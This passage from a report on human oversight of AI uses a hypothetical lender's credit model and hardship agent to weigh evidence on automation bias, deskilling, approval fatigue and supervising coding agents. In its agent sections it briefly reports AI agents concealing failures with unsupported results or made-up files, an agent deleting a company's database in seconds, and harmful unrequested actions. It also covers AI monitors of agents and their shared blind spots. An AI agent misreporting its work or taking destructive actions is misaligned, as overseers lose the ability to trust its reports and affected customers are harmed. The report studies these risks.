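If these measures aren't enough, the lender should not use the system for that decision. The Global Privacy Assembly warns that human oversight is not an adequate remedy for a fundamentally flawed system, and that organisations must first decide whether using AI is appropriate at all. A reasonable test is whether the organisation and the people affected could bear the highest error rate consistent with the evidence. If B might be wrong in 10 per cent of cases, the expected loss could reach $200 per case, and a lender that earns $150 per case should not use it on those terms. Limiting B to smaller loans might reduce the loss from each error to $200 and the expected loss to $20 per case. The lender would still need to compare B with loan officers deciding alone, because they also make mistakes and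 the lender may never have measured how many.

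## Can people catch the errors of a system they cannot see into?

People who review an opaque system's recommendations catch some of its errors, but they also accept errors they might have avoided by working alone. The lender's review of System B, its credit model, is worth its cost only if loan officers catch enough mistakes, and the catch rates used so far, 30 and 5 per cent, are assumptions. Most measurements come from medicine, where researchers can establish the right answer and compare it with the reviewer's decision. The reviewers in these studies judge one recommendation at a time, which is a different job from supervising an agent through many steps.

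### Experts who follow wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-4o, which they were free to ignore. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that all had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half received the model's unaltered advice. The other half received advice in which the researchers had planted errors on three of the six cases. Assessors who didn't know which advice a doctor had received gave the first group an average score of 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the loss on them was about 28 points. It was probably larger among doctors who read the flawed advice,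 because only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The course did not fully protect these doctors from wrong advice, but it may still have helped them. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the trial included no untrained doctors for comparison. It also had no group that worked without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors who received flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

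*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compares medical experts' estimates of the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after they saw an AI system's advice. An answer counted as right if it put the share on the correct side of 25 per cent. In 67 of 560 assessments, experts dropped their initial answer and adopted the AI system's opposite one. They corrected a mistake 29 times and abandoned a right answer 38 times, which left nine fewer correct judgements overall. Experts abandoned a right answer in about 7 per cent of all assessments, but the share must be higher among cases where the advice was wrong, since the 560 also include cases where it was right. Time pressure did not make experts give in to the advice more often, but when they gave in under pressure, their estimates were further from the truth.

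An older mammography experiment found a much larger effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Implied result over the 40 images |
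|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column assumes that the two rates held across all 40 images. The suggestions alone were right for 28 of the 40, or 70 per cent, so review by the less experienced groups made the results worse, and review by the most experienced radiologists barely improved them. These figures can't predict results in a hospital, because the AI system was simulated, its error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which may also have encouraged trust.

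Reviewers can also miss an error because the system flagged nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI system missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without the system to 39 per cent with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. Experiments that test only whether people follow incorrect advice do not measure this danger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, acknowledges this limitation in its own design. At the lender, an officer may read a file less carefully because B has recommended approval.

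### What makes reviewers more critical

People sometimes correct a machine's errors more often than a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms from 220 women. The first reader was either a commercial AI system or another radiologist. When the first reading was wrong, the second readers were about twice as likely to overturn it if the AI system had made it. They also corrected more errors when they knew whether the first reader was a person or a machine. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI system as first reader, at 80.8 per cent against 85.0 per cent, because it raised more false alarms than the radiologists did.

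Second readers caught some kinds of error much more often than others. They dismissed 63 per cent of the AI system's false alarms about benign macrocalcifications (large calcium deposits), but only 21 per cent of those about benign masses. An average catch rate can therefore hide a type of error that reviewers usually let through.

According to the study's table of outcomes, which covers 1,760 double readings, second readers corrected 213 of 446 wrong first readings (48 per cent) and changed 68 of 1,314 correct ones to wrong ones (5.2 per cent). Review removed more errors than it added because a quarter of the first readings were wrong. At the same two rates, it would add more errors than it removed if fewer than about 10 per cent of first readings were wrong. This calculation treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, which no screening programme would do, but it shows why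 a review process that helps with an inaccurate system can do harm with an accurate one.

People are less likely to disagree with a system when disagreeing takes more effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong suggestions. Sceptics of AI found errors more reliably than people who favoured it, and attitude predicted performance better than any demographic factor. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. The participants were online workers on a short task, so professionals who answer for their decisions may behave differently. The lender should still avoid a form that lets an officer accept B's recommendation with one click but requires a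 written paragraph to reject it. It could ask for a short reason in both cases.

### Discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist a system that discriminated (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). Researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany, who each chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had performed well or repaid generously.

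One group of participants decided alone. Another had advice from a "generic" AI system that used gender and nationality and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. A third had advice from a "fair" system that used neither. The generic system was less opaque than B because its screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. The researchers had also warned participants that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

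Participants followed the generic system as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the generic one. The generic system also led participants to discriminate against Italians. So people who could see that a system took gender into account, and knew why that was a problem, did not discount its advice enough to cancel the effect.

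Yet participants often rejected the advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either system. Weak influence can still do a lot of harm across many decisions. If advice tips 5 choices in 100 against women, individual managers probably won't notice, but it changes 500 outcomes in 10,000.

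HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people did follow biased suggestions. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, and four of the five were equally qualified. Because the files showed so little difference between candidates, participants had few grounds for disagreeing with the suggestions, which may partly explain why this result differs from the European one.

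The European study, which the EDPS refers to as field experiments, ran online, and adding up numbers is not much like a real job. In later interviews, 13 volunteers from the study said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override a system. A bank can't rely on its staff to correct a bias they believe the bank wants.

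### Do explanations and simpler models help?

Experiments have mostly failed to find that showing people how a system works helps them catch its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight features of the apartment, and participants saw either its formula or only its output. Those who saw the formula of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its good predictions more closely. Participants who saw a model's formula were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, which the researchers suspected was due to information overload.

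In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people an AI system about as accurate as they were and asked them to judge the tone of product reviews or answer law-school admission questions. People did better with the system than without it, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong. The EDPS cites another 2021 experiment, in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. Their accuracy fell when wrong recommendations came with explanations that were limited but easy to interpret.

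More recent work gives little reason to expect a different result from today's systems. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in incorrect recommendations. In a 2025 radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants saw a heatmap of the image as well as the AI system's verdict. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the system was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). If the system were wrong in a tenth of cases, participants would still gain 11.6 points on average (0.9 × 13.4 − 0.1 × 4.8). The heatmap and verdict together were therefore useful as assistance, but they did not enable people to catch the system's errors.

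Explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone, according to the survey of earlier research in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). If System C, the lender's hardship agent, reports a borrower's income and quotes her letter, the income is easy to check. A list of the factors that most affected System B's score gives a loan officer nothing to check the score against. She learns that a recent house move counted against the applicant, but not whether it should have.

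These findings are compatible with Rudin's case for readable models. The apartment experiments tested laypeople who saw one prediction at a time, whereas Rudin's team found mistakes in New York's grid data by studying whole models at length. The lender may benefit from a readable scorecard because an analyst can examine it before use, even if the officers who apply it catch no more errors than they do with B.

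In a trial published in June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained doctors received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three language models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The light showed doctors which cases to check more carefully, which an explanation of a single answer may not do. It will fail whenever the rating models make the same mistake as the advising model, and doctors could come to trust the light as uncritically as they trusted the advice.

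### When a person and an AI system do better together

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) report a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combinations tended to do worse than the better partner when making decisions and better when creating content. They also tended to beat the better partner when that was the person, and to fall short when it was the AI system.

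Suppose B is right about 92 per cent of applicants, officers alone are right about 85 per cent, and officers who see B's recommendation are right about 89 per cent. The lender could truthfully report that B had improved its officers' decisions, but it would have made fewer mistakes by using B alone. To improve on B, officers need to recognise which cases they can judge better than it can, and the experiments suggest that people are often poor at this. Comparing the officers with B alone is a little unfair to them, because the better partner is known only after the results are in. Officers may also have information that B lacks, such as an applicant's new job, and an experiment that gives both the same information leaves out that advantage.

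A later trial that Sánchez reviews found a similar pattern. Fifty doctors worked through complex cases, and the median score was 76 per cent for those with access to GPT-4, 74 per cent for those without it, and 92 per cent for GPT-4 alone. The researchers suggested that doctors may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression, but the trial tested neither explanation.

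Results are better where the AI system points to something that a person can inspect. A Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard breast screening by two readers or to screening with AI support. With AI support, readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 and did 44 per cent less reading. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common. The trial is far stronger evidence than an experiment with written cases, but it doesn't show that the readers improved on the AI system, because no group had AI screening alone. Sánchez suggests that AI helps with such tasks because a radiologist can check a flagged area with little effort, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. B's recommendations are more like a diagnosis than a flagged area.

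### Loss of skill

A reviewer's ability to catch errors may also decline as she uses the system. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

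The drop is unlikely to be pure chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns that other factors may have contributed. For example, the patients may have changed. According to HMP Global Learning Network, patients aged 60 or older had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma, a much stronger association than that with AI exposure (0.69 times the odds). The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but patients may have differed in unmeasured ways. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss lasts.

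People can detect more with an AI system running even if their unaided skill declines. In an earlier randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, AI support raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. Loss of skill matters most when the system fails, or when an organisation counts on its staff to notice the failure. If the lender's officers stop assessing applications themselves, they may become less able each year to tell when B is wrong. The lender could have them decide a share of applications without B, to maintain their skills and measure any decline.

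### Conditions for effective review

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sarah Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need a way to intervene, the information to evaluate a decision, the authority to override it, and intentions that fit the role. The experiments suggest how an organisation might meet these conditions, and why time, expertise and feedback also matter.

A reviewer needs information that did not come from the system. An officer who rereads the inputs B has already used can do little more than guess how to weigh them differently, but an officer who phones an employer may learn that a job has ended. For tasks that aren't urgent, the EDPS suggests reviewers record their own decision before they see the system's. This tends to reduce over-reliance, though the experts assessing tumour cells still gave up 38 correct initial answers.

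A second reviewer adds most when neither reviewer knows what the other decided. Seeing the same AI output can make reviewers less independent. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, AI support raised agreement among radiologists from 0.52 to 0.74, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement may have risen partly because more of them were right. When at least five of the radiologists contradicted the AI system, they were correct in 76 of 86 cases, so disagreement shared by several specialists is a strong warning sign that the system is wrong.

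A lender's policy can promise officers enough time to check applications, but their workload can take that time away. If an officer needs 12 minutes to check an application properly, she can review 40 in an eight-hour day. If the lender gives her 80, she has only half the time she needs for each. The EDPS describes social media moderators who have seconds to judge each item, and Robodebt staff whose targets rewarded issuing more debt notices over issuing accurate ones.

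In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still misjudged more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. The EDPS recommends training that includes examples of the system's failures, because research has found that direct exposure to failures can reduce automation bias. The Pakistani trial suggests that a general course on AI is not enough. Officers should see B's own past mistakes, including the types that are hardest to recognise.

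Reviewers also need to be able to disagree with the system without being punished. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could formally override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from above. The EDPS also reports that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases. Officers may have followed them so often because the system was good, because they were timid, or both, and only comparing the recommendations with outcomes could distinguish these explanations.

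A reviewer needs feedback to learn which of her disagreements were right. The banking and recruitment staff in the European study complained that they had none. Airport security offers a model, in which software inserts fictional threats into the X-ray images screeners watch and tells them at once whether they caught each one. Loan officers get little feedback of this kind, so the lender would have to supply it through the planted errors and small trial loans described earlier.

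The EDPS supports these conditions with past failures and separate experiments rather than a trial of all the conditions together. An organisation that meets them all can reasonably expect to catch more errors than one that meets none, but it can't tell from this evidence how many more.

### What laboratory studies cannot show

AI systems make errors far more often in experiments than in most workplaces. The doctors in Pakistan saw three wrong recommendations in six cases. If B is wrong once in 200 applications and an officer reviews 20 a day, she will take about 30 working days to see three. After weeks of correct recommendations, she may be less alert than the doctors were. But frequent errors may either make participants more suspicious or wear down their confidence in their own judgement, so it isn't certain which way the experiments are biased.

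A one-hour laboratory session also doesn't reproduce the consequences, colleagues and past experience that people have at work. A radiologist can ask for a second opinion or another scan, and will remember a patient whose cancer she missed. She may also be tired, behind schedule and worried about blame. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability, all of which differ between a laboratory and a workplace.

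Asking staff how they use a system doesn't settle whether they catch its errors. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a 2026 survey of 65 radiologists who used a tool for detecting bleeding in the skull. Only 3 per cent said they trusted the tool when it conflicted with their first impression, and fewer than one in five thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. These radiologists may well ignore the tool when it is wrong, and perhaps also when it is right, but the survey did not record their decisions.

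Sánchez notes that in the medical research, the evidence of benefit comes from large trials with real patients, while the evidence of harm comes mostly from small or simulated studies. The harm may be modest in practice, or researchers may have rarely designed a large trial to look for it, because most trials are set up to detect a benefit. The lender can therefore use the experiments to predict which of B's errors its officers are likely to miss, but it has to measure the catch rate on its own cases, with its own staff working at their normal pace.

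## Can people supervise agents that act on their own?

Bainbridge thought that the human monitor of an automatic system had an impossible task. She also argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that automating an industrial process makes its operators worse at their remaining job. The more the system can do, the more their skills and awareness of the situation decline, so they are least ready to step in when it matters most. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents.

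Both parts of it apply to System C, the lender's hardship agent. A case worker who used to write ten repayment plans a day gets out of practice once C writes them. She also knows nothing about a case until something goes wrong, and the cases that go wrong are often the unusual ones. A plant operator's job was monitoring, whereas an agent's user, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, is often trying to get her own work done at the same time. But staff can usually pause an agent if they notice the problem in time, while a chemical reaction continues as the operator thinks.

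### Following a process instead of judging an answer

A loan officer who reviews a recommendation from System B, the credit model, judges one answer before it has any effect. Suppose C takes 12 steps to deal with a borrower. At step 3 it opens the account of another customer with the same name, at step 9 it writes to the borrower, and at step 10 a case worker checks its work. The plan she sees fits the income and debts that C has recorded, so she will not notice the mistake unless she goes back to step 3, and even then she will be too late to stop the letter.

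She can't read every step C takes. At 600 cases an hour, C takes 7,200 steps an hour. At five seconds a step, she would need ten hours to read one hour of C's work.

Besides the agent's actions, the record includes its written reasoning, the tools it selects, the instructions it passes to them and its exchanges with other agents. Some of this can be false. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, agents concealed failures by giving unsupported results, substituting another source for one they couldn't reach, or making up files. C might report that it had changed an instalment when the change had failed, so the case worker needs to compare C's report with the loan system's records.

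### How long the tasks have become

The evaluator METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year.

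A 27-hour horizon refers to how long the work would take a person, not how long the agent runs. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that is five times faster would produce more than three working days' worth of output in under six hours. A supervisor who could check it in a tenth of the time a person would take to do the work would still need 2.7 hours, and about half of the attempts at tasks of that length would have failed.

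The trend is better established than the exact figures. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent however he handled uncertainty about the human completion times. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

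Horizons on everyday work also seem to be much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measurements with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Models are also weaker where success depends on judgement. METR's staff scored evaluations designed by AI and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So agents are improving fastest at long tasks that software can check. Only part of C's work is like that, so the lender can't use METR's chart to judge its need for supervisors.

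### How developers oversee their agents

Software developers were among the first to give agents real work, and they can test much of what the agents produce. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers, each lasting about an hour, in July and August 2025. All 17 used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run, then grouped the answers into four kinds of oversight work.

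The first two take place before the agent starts. Developers set limits, for example by listing things the agent must never delete. They also plan with the agent, splitting a large task into small pieces that they can test separately, or writing the crucial lines of code themselves to show it which approach to take. One developer learned not to leave a whole project to an agent, because it would make an important technical decision in one part and a different one elsewhere hours later.

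Hardly any developers watched the agent at work. Most never set out to read its reasoning, and the rest skimmed it. They noticed trouble through rough signs, such as a run that went on for too long. Their attempts to correct the agent often failed. One developer found that it kept going wrong even with the right information, so he had to stop it, rewrite his instructions and start again.

The developers talked most about reviewing finished work, and they found an agent's code harder to review than their own. One developer who wanted a small change, such as a font size, spent a long time working out code she had not written. After each correction, developers felt they had to review everything again because the agent might have changed other parts.

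They coped by taking shortcuts. Some assumed the agent had followed its plan, although developers in the same study complained of agents that strayed from the task. Some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, which is safe only if the tests are good. Others skimmed the output or the agent's summary of its changes. They tended to trust the agent when the work was unfamiliar. One shipped a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month before, and said that every line looked legitimate. Another gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when they agreed, which is weak evidence if both make the same kinds of mistake.

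Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That is fair given how much code the agents produce, but the interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, and most tasks were small, which helps to explain why so few people watched the agents in real time. The researchers acknowledge that the four-part division partly reflects the questions they asked. For the lender, the most worrying difference is that C's case workers have no equivalent of a test suite, because no software can run a repayment plan to see whether the borrower will manage on it.

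### What changes as users gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless users changed the setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions.

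Anthropic concludes that experienced users change how they supervise. Instead of approving each action, they let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the figures have other possible explanations. Anyone who signed up after 19 September 2025 and had reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day, and people who work that intensively may have differed from other users from the start. They may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. A user who no longer sees approval prompts has to interrupt the agent to stop an action she would once have rejected, so she could interrupt more often while stopping fewer mistakes overall.

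Many interruptions have little to do with safety. In 32 per cent of the interruptions in Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 per cent, they interrupted because they found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. If the 32 per cent share also holds for experienced users, they correct or inform the agent in roughly 3 turns out of 100.

The agent also stops to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps when the agent recognises that it is uncertain, but not with the namesake's account at step 3, where nothing would prompt C to ask.

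Among organisations that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex. Only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 in a sample of almost a million. A Claude model classified the actions and sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when they had none, so the true rates of human involvement are probably lower. The data cover one company's customers, and almost half of the actions were software engineering. The main limitation is that the data show how often people step in but not whether they do so at the right moments, which would take an experiment with known errors to measure.

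### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve one action after another may stop reading what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's requests for permission but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents.

The 97 per cent approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent. Users reject plans more often, which suggests carelessness about commands more strongly, but they may reject a plan because they would prefer another approach, and few people have preferences about a routine command.

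Stronger evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

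Fatigue explains only part of the failure, since even fresh testers let through five in six dangerous commands. Suppose a case worker sees 500 of C's requests in a day, and 5 of them are harmful. If she catches 5 per cent of the harmful requests, she stops one every four days on average. If the lender cut the requests to 40, still including the 5 harmful ones, and she caught 17 per cent of those 5, she would stop almost one a day. That is more than three times as many, but she would still miss about four of the five.

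People may take more care with their own files than these testers did with a stranger's. Anthropic also published the results to support a product change. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans send each action to an automated check by default, instead of to the user. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent. Human testers had refused 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding a person to approve every action would have raised the share of the 1,053 caught by about half a percentage point.

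Anthropic's figures from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Nobody assigned users to either mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

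Before the default changed, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks, and 62 per cent of users had at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking before it ran commands. An organisation whose policy requires approval of each action may find that its staff have turned off the approval prompts.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

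Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents, as companies design them, not only tires people but also damages the abilities they need to supervise ("oversight degrades the overseer"). An agent produces more than a person can follow and repeatedly asks for approval, so users fall back on quick judgements. As they do less of the underlying work, they lose the skill to recognise a bad step. Their approvals may then make the agent worse. If developers train a model on what users approve, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim.

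The paper takes a position and reports no new experiment. Its evidence includes research that links sustained use of AI to weaker critical thinking and vigilance, users' own accounts of finding it hard to pay attention, and a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions. Little of this is about supervising agents. For example, brain activity during essay writing doesn't show whether someone can spot a wrong account number. The paper also relies on the interview study of developers that Passi co-wrote. The developers were interviewed at only one point in time, so the study can show that they use shortcuts but not that their abilities had declined.

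Tiredness is different from a lasting loss of skill. The testers' fall from 17 to 5 per cent happened within a session, and a rest might have reversed it. The Polish colonoscopy study offers some evidence of a longer-lasting decline, but it studied a different task and has the weaknesses already described. Nobody seems to have tracked the catch rates of the same supervisors of agents over months. The feedback loop through training is a reasonable worry, though Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential".

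To reduce tiredness, they suggest enforced breaks, shifts for long-running tasks, and reviewing related actions in batches. To prevent loss of skill, they would have supervisors regularly do the work without AI. Supervisors might also record their own view before they see the agent's, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind, so that they think before they approve. An organisation could plant known errors and give anyone who misses them a break or more training, or watch for review times that shrink while approval rates stay the same. Supervisors should not benefit from approving the work, and their targets should not reward volume.

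Some of these measures could backfire. A case worker who has to answer a reflective question 200 times a day will soon paste in the same answer, so the lender would have to keep such questions for high-stakes moments, as the paper recommends. Measuring review times is workplace surveillance, and staff who know about it can leave a page open for longer without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge these risks and note that users may dislike systems that make them rely on AI less. They list ideas from other fields, and no trial has yet tested the whole set on people who supervise agents.

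One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as a plan unfolds, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to settle. These points show that adapting is harder, but people may still do it. Anthropic's experienced users had clearly changed their habits, though nobody knows whether for the better. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are needed, but a tired or unskilled reader gets little from a more detailed log. A third objection is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that a system flexible enough to serve people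 with conflicting needs will sometimes fail.

A harder objection is that an organisation might do better to stop depending on supervisors' alertness than to spend money restoring it. If people catch few errors even when fresh, tighter permissions may prevent more harm than breaks and training. This is consistent with the paper, which also recommends limits on what an agent may do without approval and machine checks where no judgement is needed. But somebody still has to handle the cases that the limits and checks can't settle, and that person needs the skills that Mitchell and colleagues want to protect.

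### Approving steps, approving plans, or monitoring

An organisation can have people approve each step, approve a plan before the agent carries it out, or monitor the work and stop it if necessary. The table shows estimates of what each option would involve for C, assuming it takes five seconds to approve a step and 30 seconds to approve a plan.

| Arrangement | Staff time per hour of C's work | What a case worker is likely to miss |
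|---|---|---|
| Approve each step | 10 hours for 7,200 steps | Errors that show only across several steps, and most harmful steps once she is tired |
| Approve each plan | 5 hours for 600 plans | Departures from the plan, and wrong facts behind it |
| Monitor and stop | 1 hour for one person | Anything that takes effect before she notices it |

In principle, step-by-step approval gives people the most control. It suits an agent that takes a few slow, consequential steps, which a person can consider one at a time. For C, it would either stop the work or lead people to approve steps without thinking. Anthropic argues that rules shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents and gains from less friction, but Mitchell and colleagues, who have no such product, also want approvals kept for decisions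 that need human judgement. The two sides disagree more about whether users who stop approving steps will stay alert enough to intervene.

The case worker can understand a plan such as "halve the instalment for three months", whereas she may not understand a single database command. She also reviews the plan before the letter goes out. But her approval doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow the plan, which is the same weakness as in the developers' first shortcut. The lender can partly fix this by having the loan system reject any change that differs from the approved plan. This check won't catch errors in the plan itself, so if the plan concerns the wrong customer's account, the loan system will still enforce it.

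Monitoring takes the least time and lets the agent work fastest. It depends on a signal that something is wrong, enough time to act on it, and a safe way to stop, any of which the case worker may lack. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds. Stopping is easier in software development than at the lender. A developer whose agent makes a mistake can usually discard the work and start again, but by the time the case worker stops C, it may have changed the account and written to the borrower, leaving a half-finished case to sort out. Monitoring therefore suits work that staff can reverse and in which errors show up quickly.

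Organisations can combine these arrangements by having people approve plans in unusual cases and monitor the rest. Which steps should have a checkpoint depends on the system and its use. Organisations can also have other AI systems watch an agent and alert a person. Fatigue doesn't affect these systems, and Anthropic's check blocked as large a share of dangerous commands late in a session as early on. Their main limit, as with any AI system that checks another, is that both systems can miss the same problems. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A monitor also doesn't solve the problem of limited human attention. If it flagged 1 per cent of C's steps, the case worker would receive an alert every 50 seconds.

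## How can an organisation match its oversight to the system?

Supervisors can check only a fraction of what a fast system does, so an organisation has to choose where to focus their attention. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre suggests looking at six attributes of a system. Each attribute has questions, and a "yes" indicates higher risk. The right-hand column gives the answers for the lender.

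| Attribute | What the organisation should ask | Lender's systems with a "yes" |
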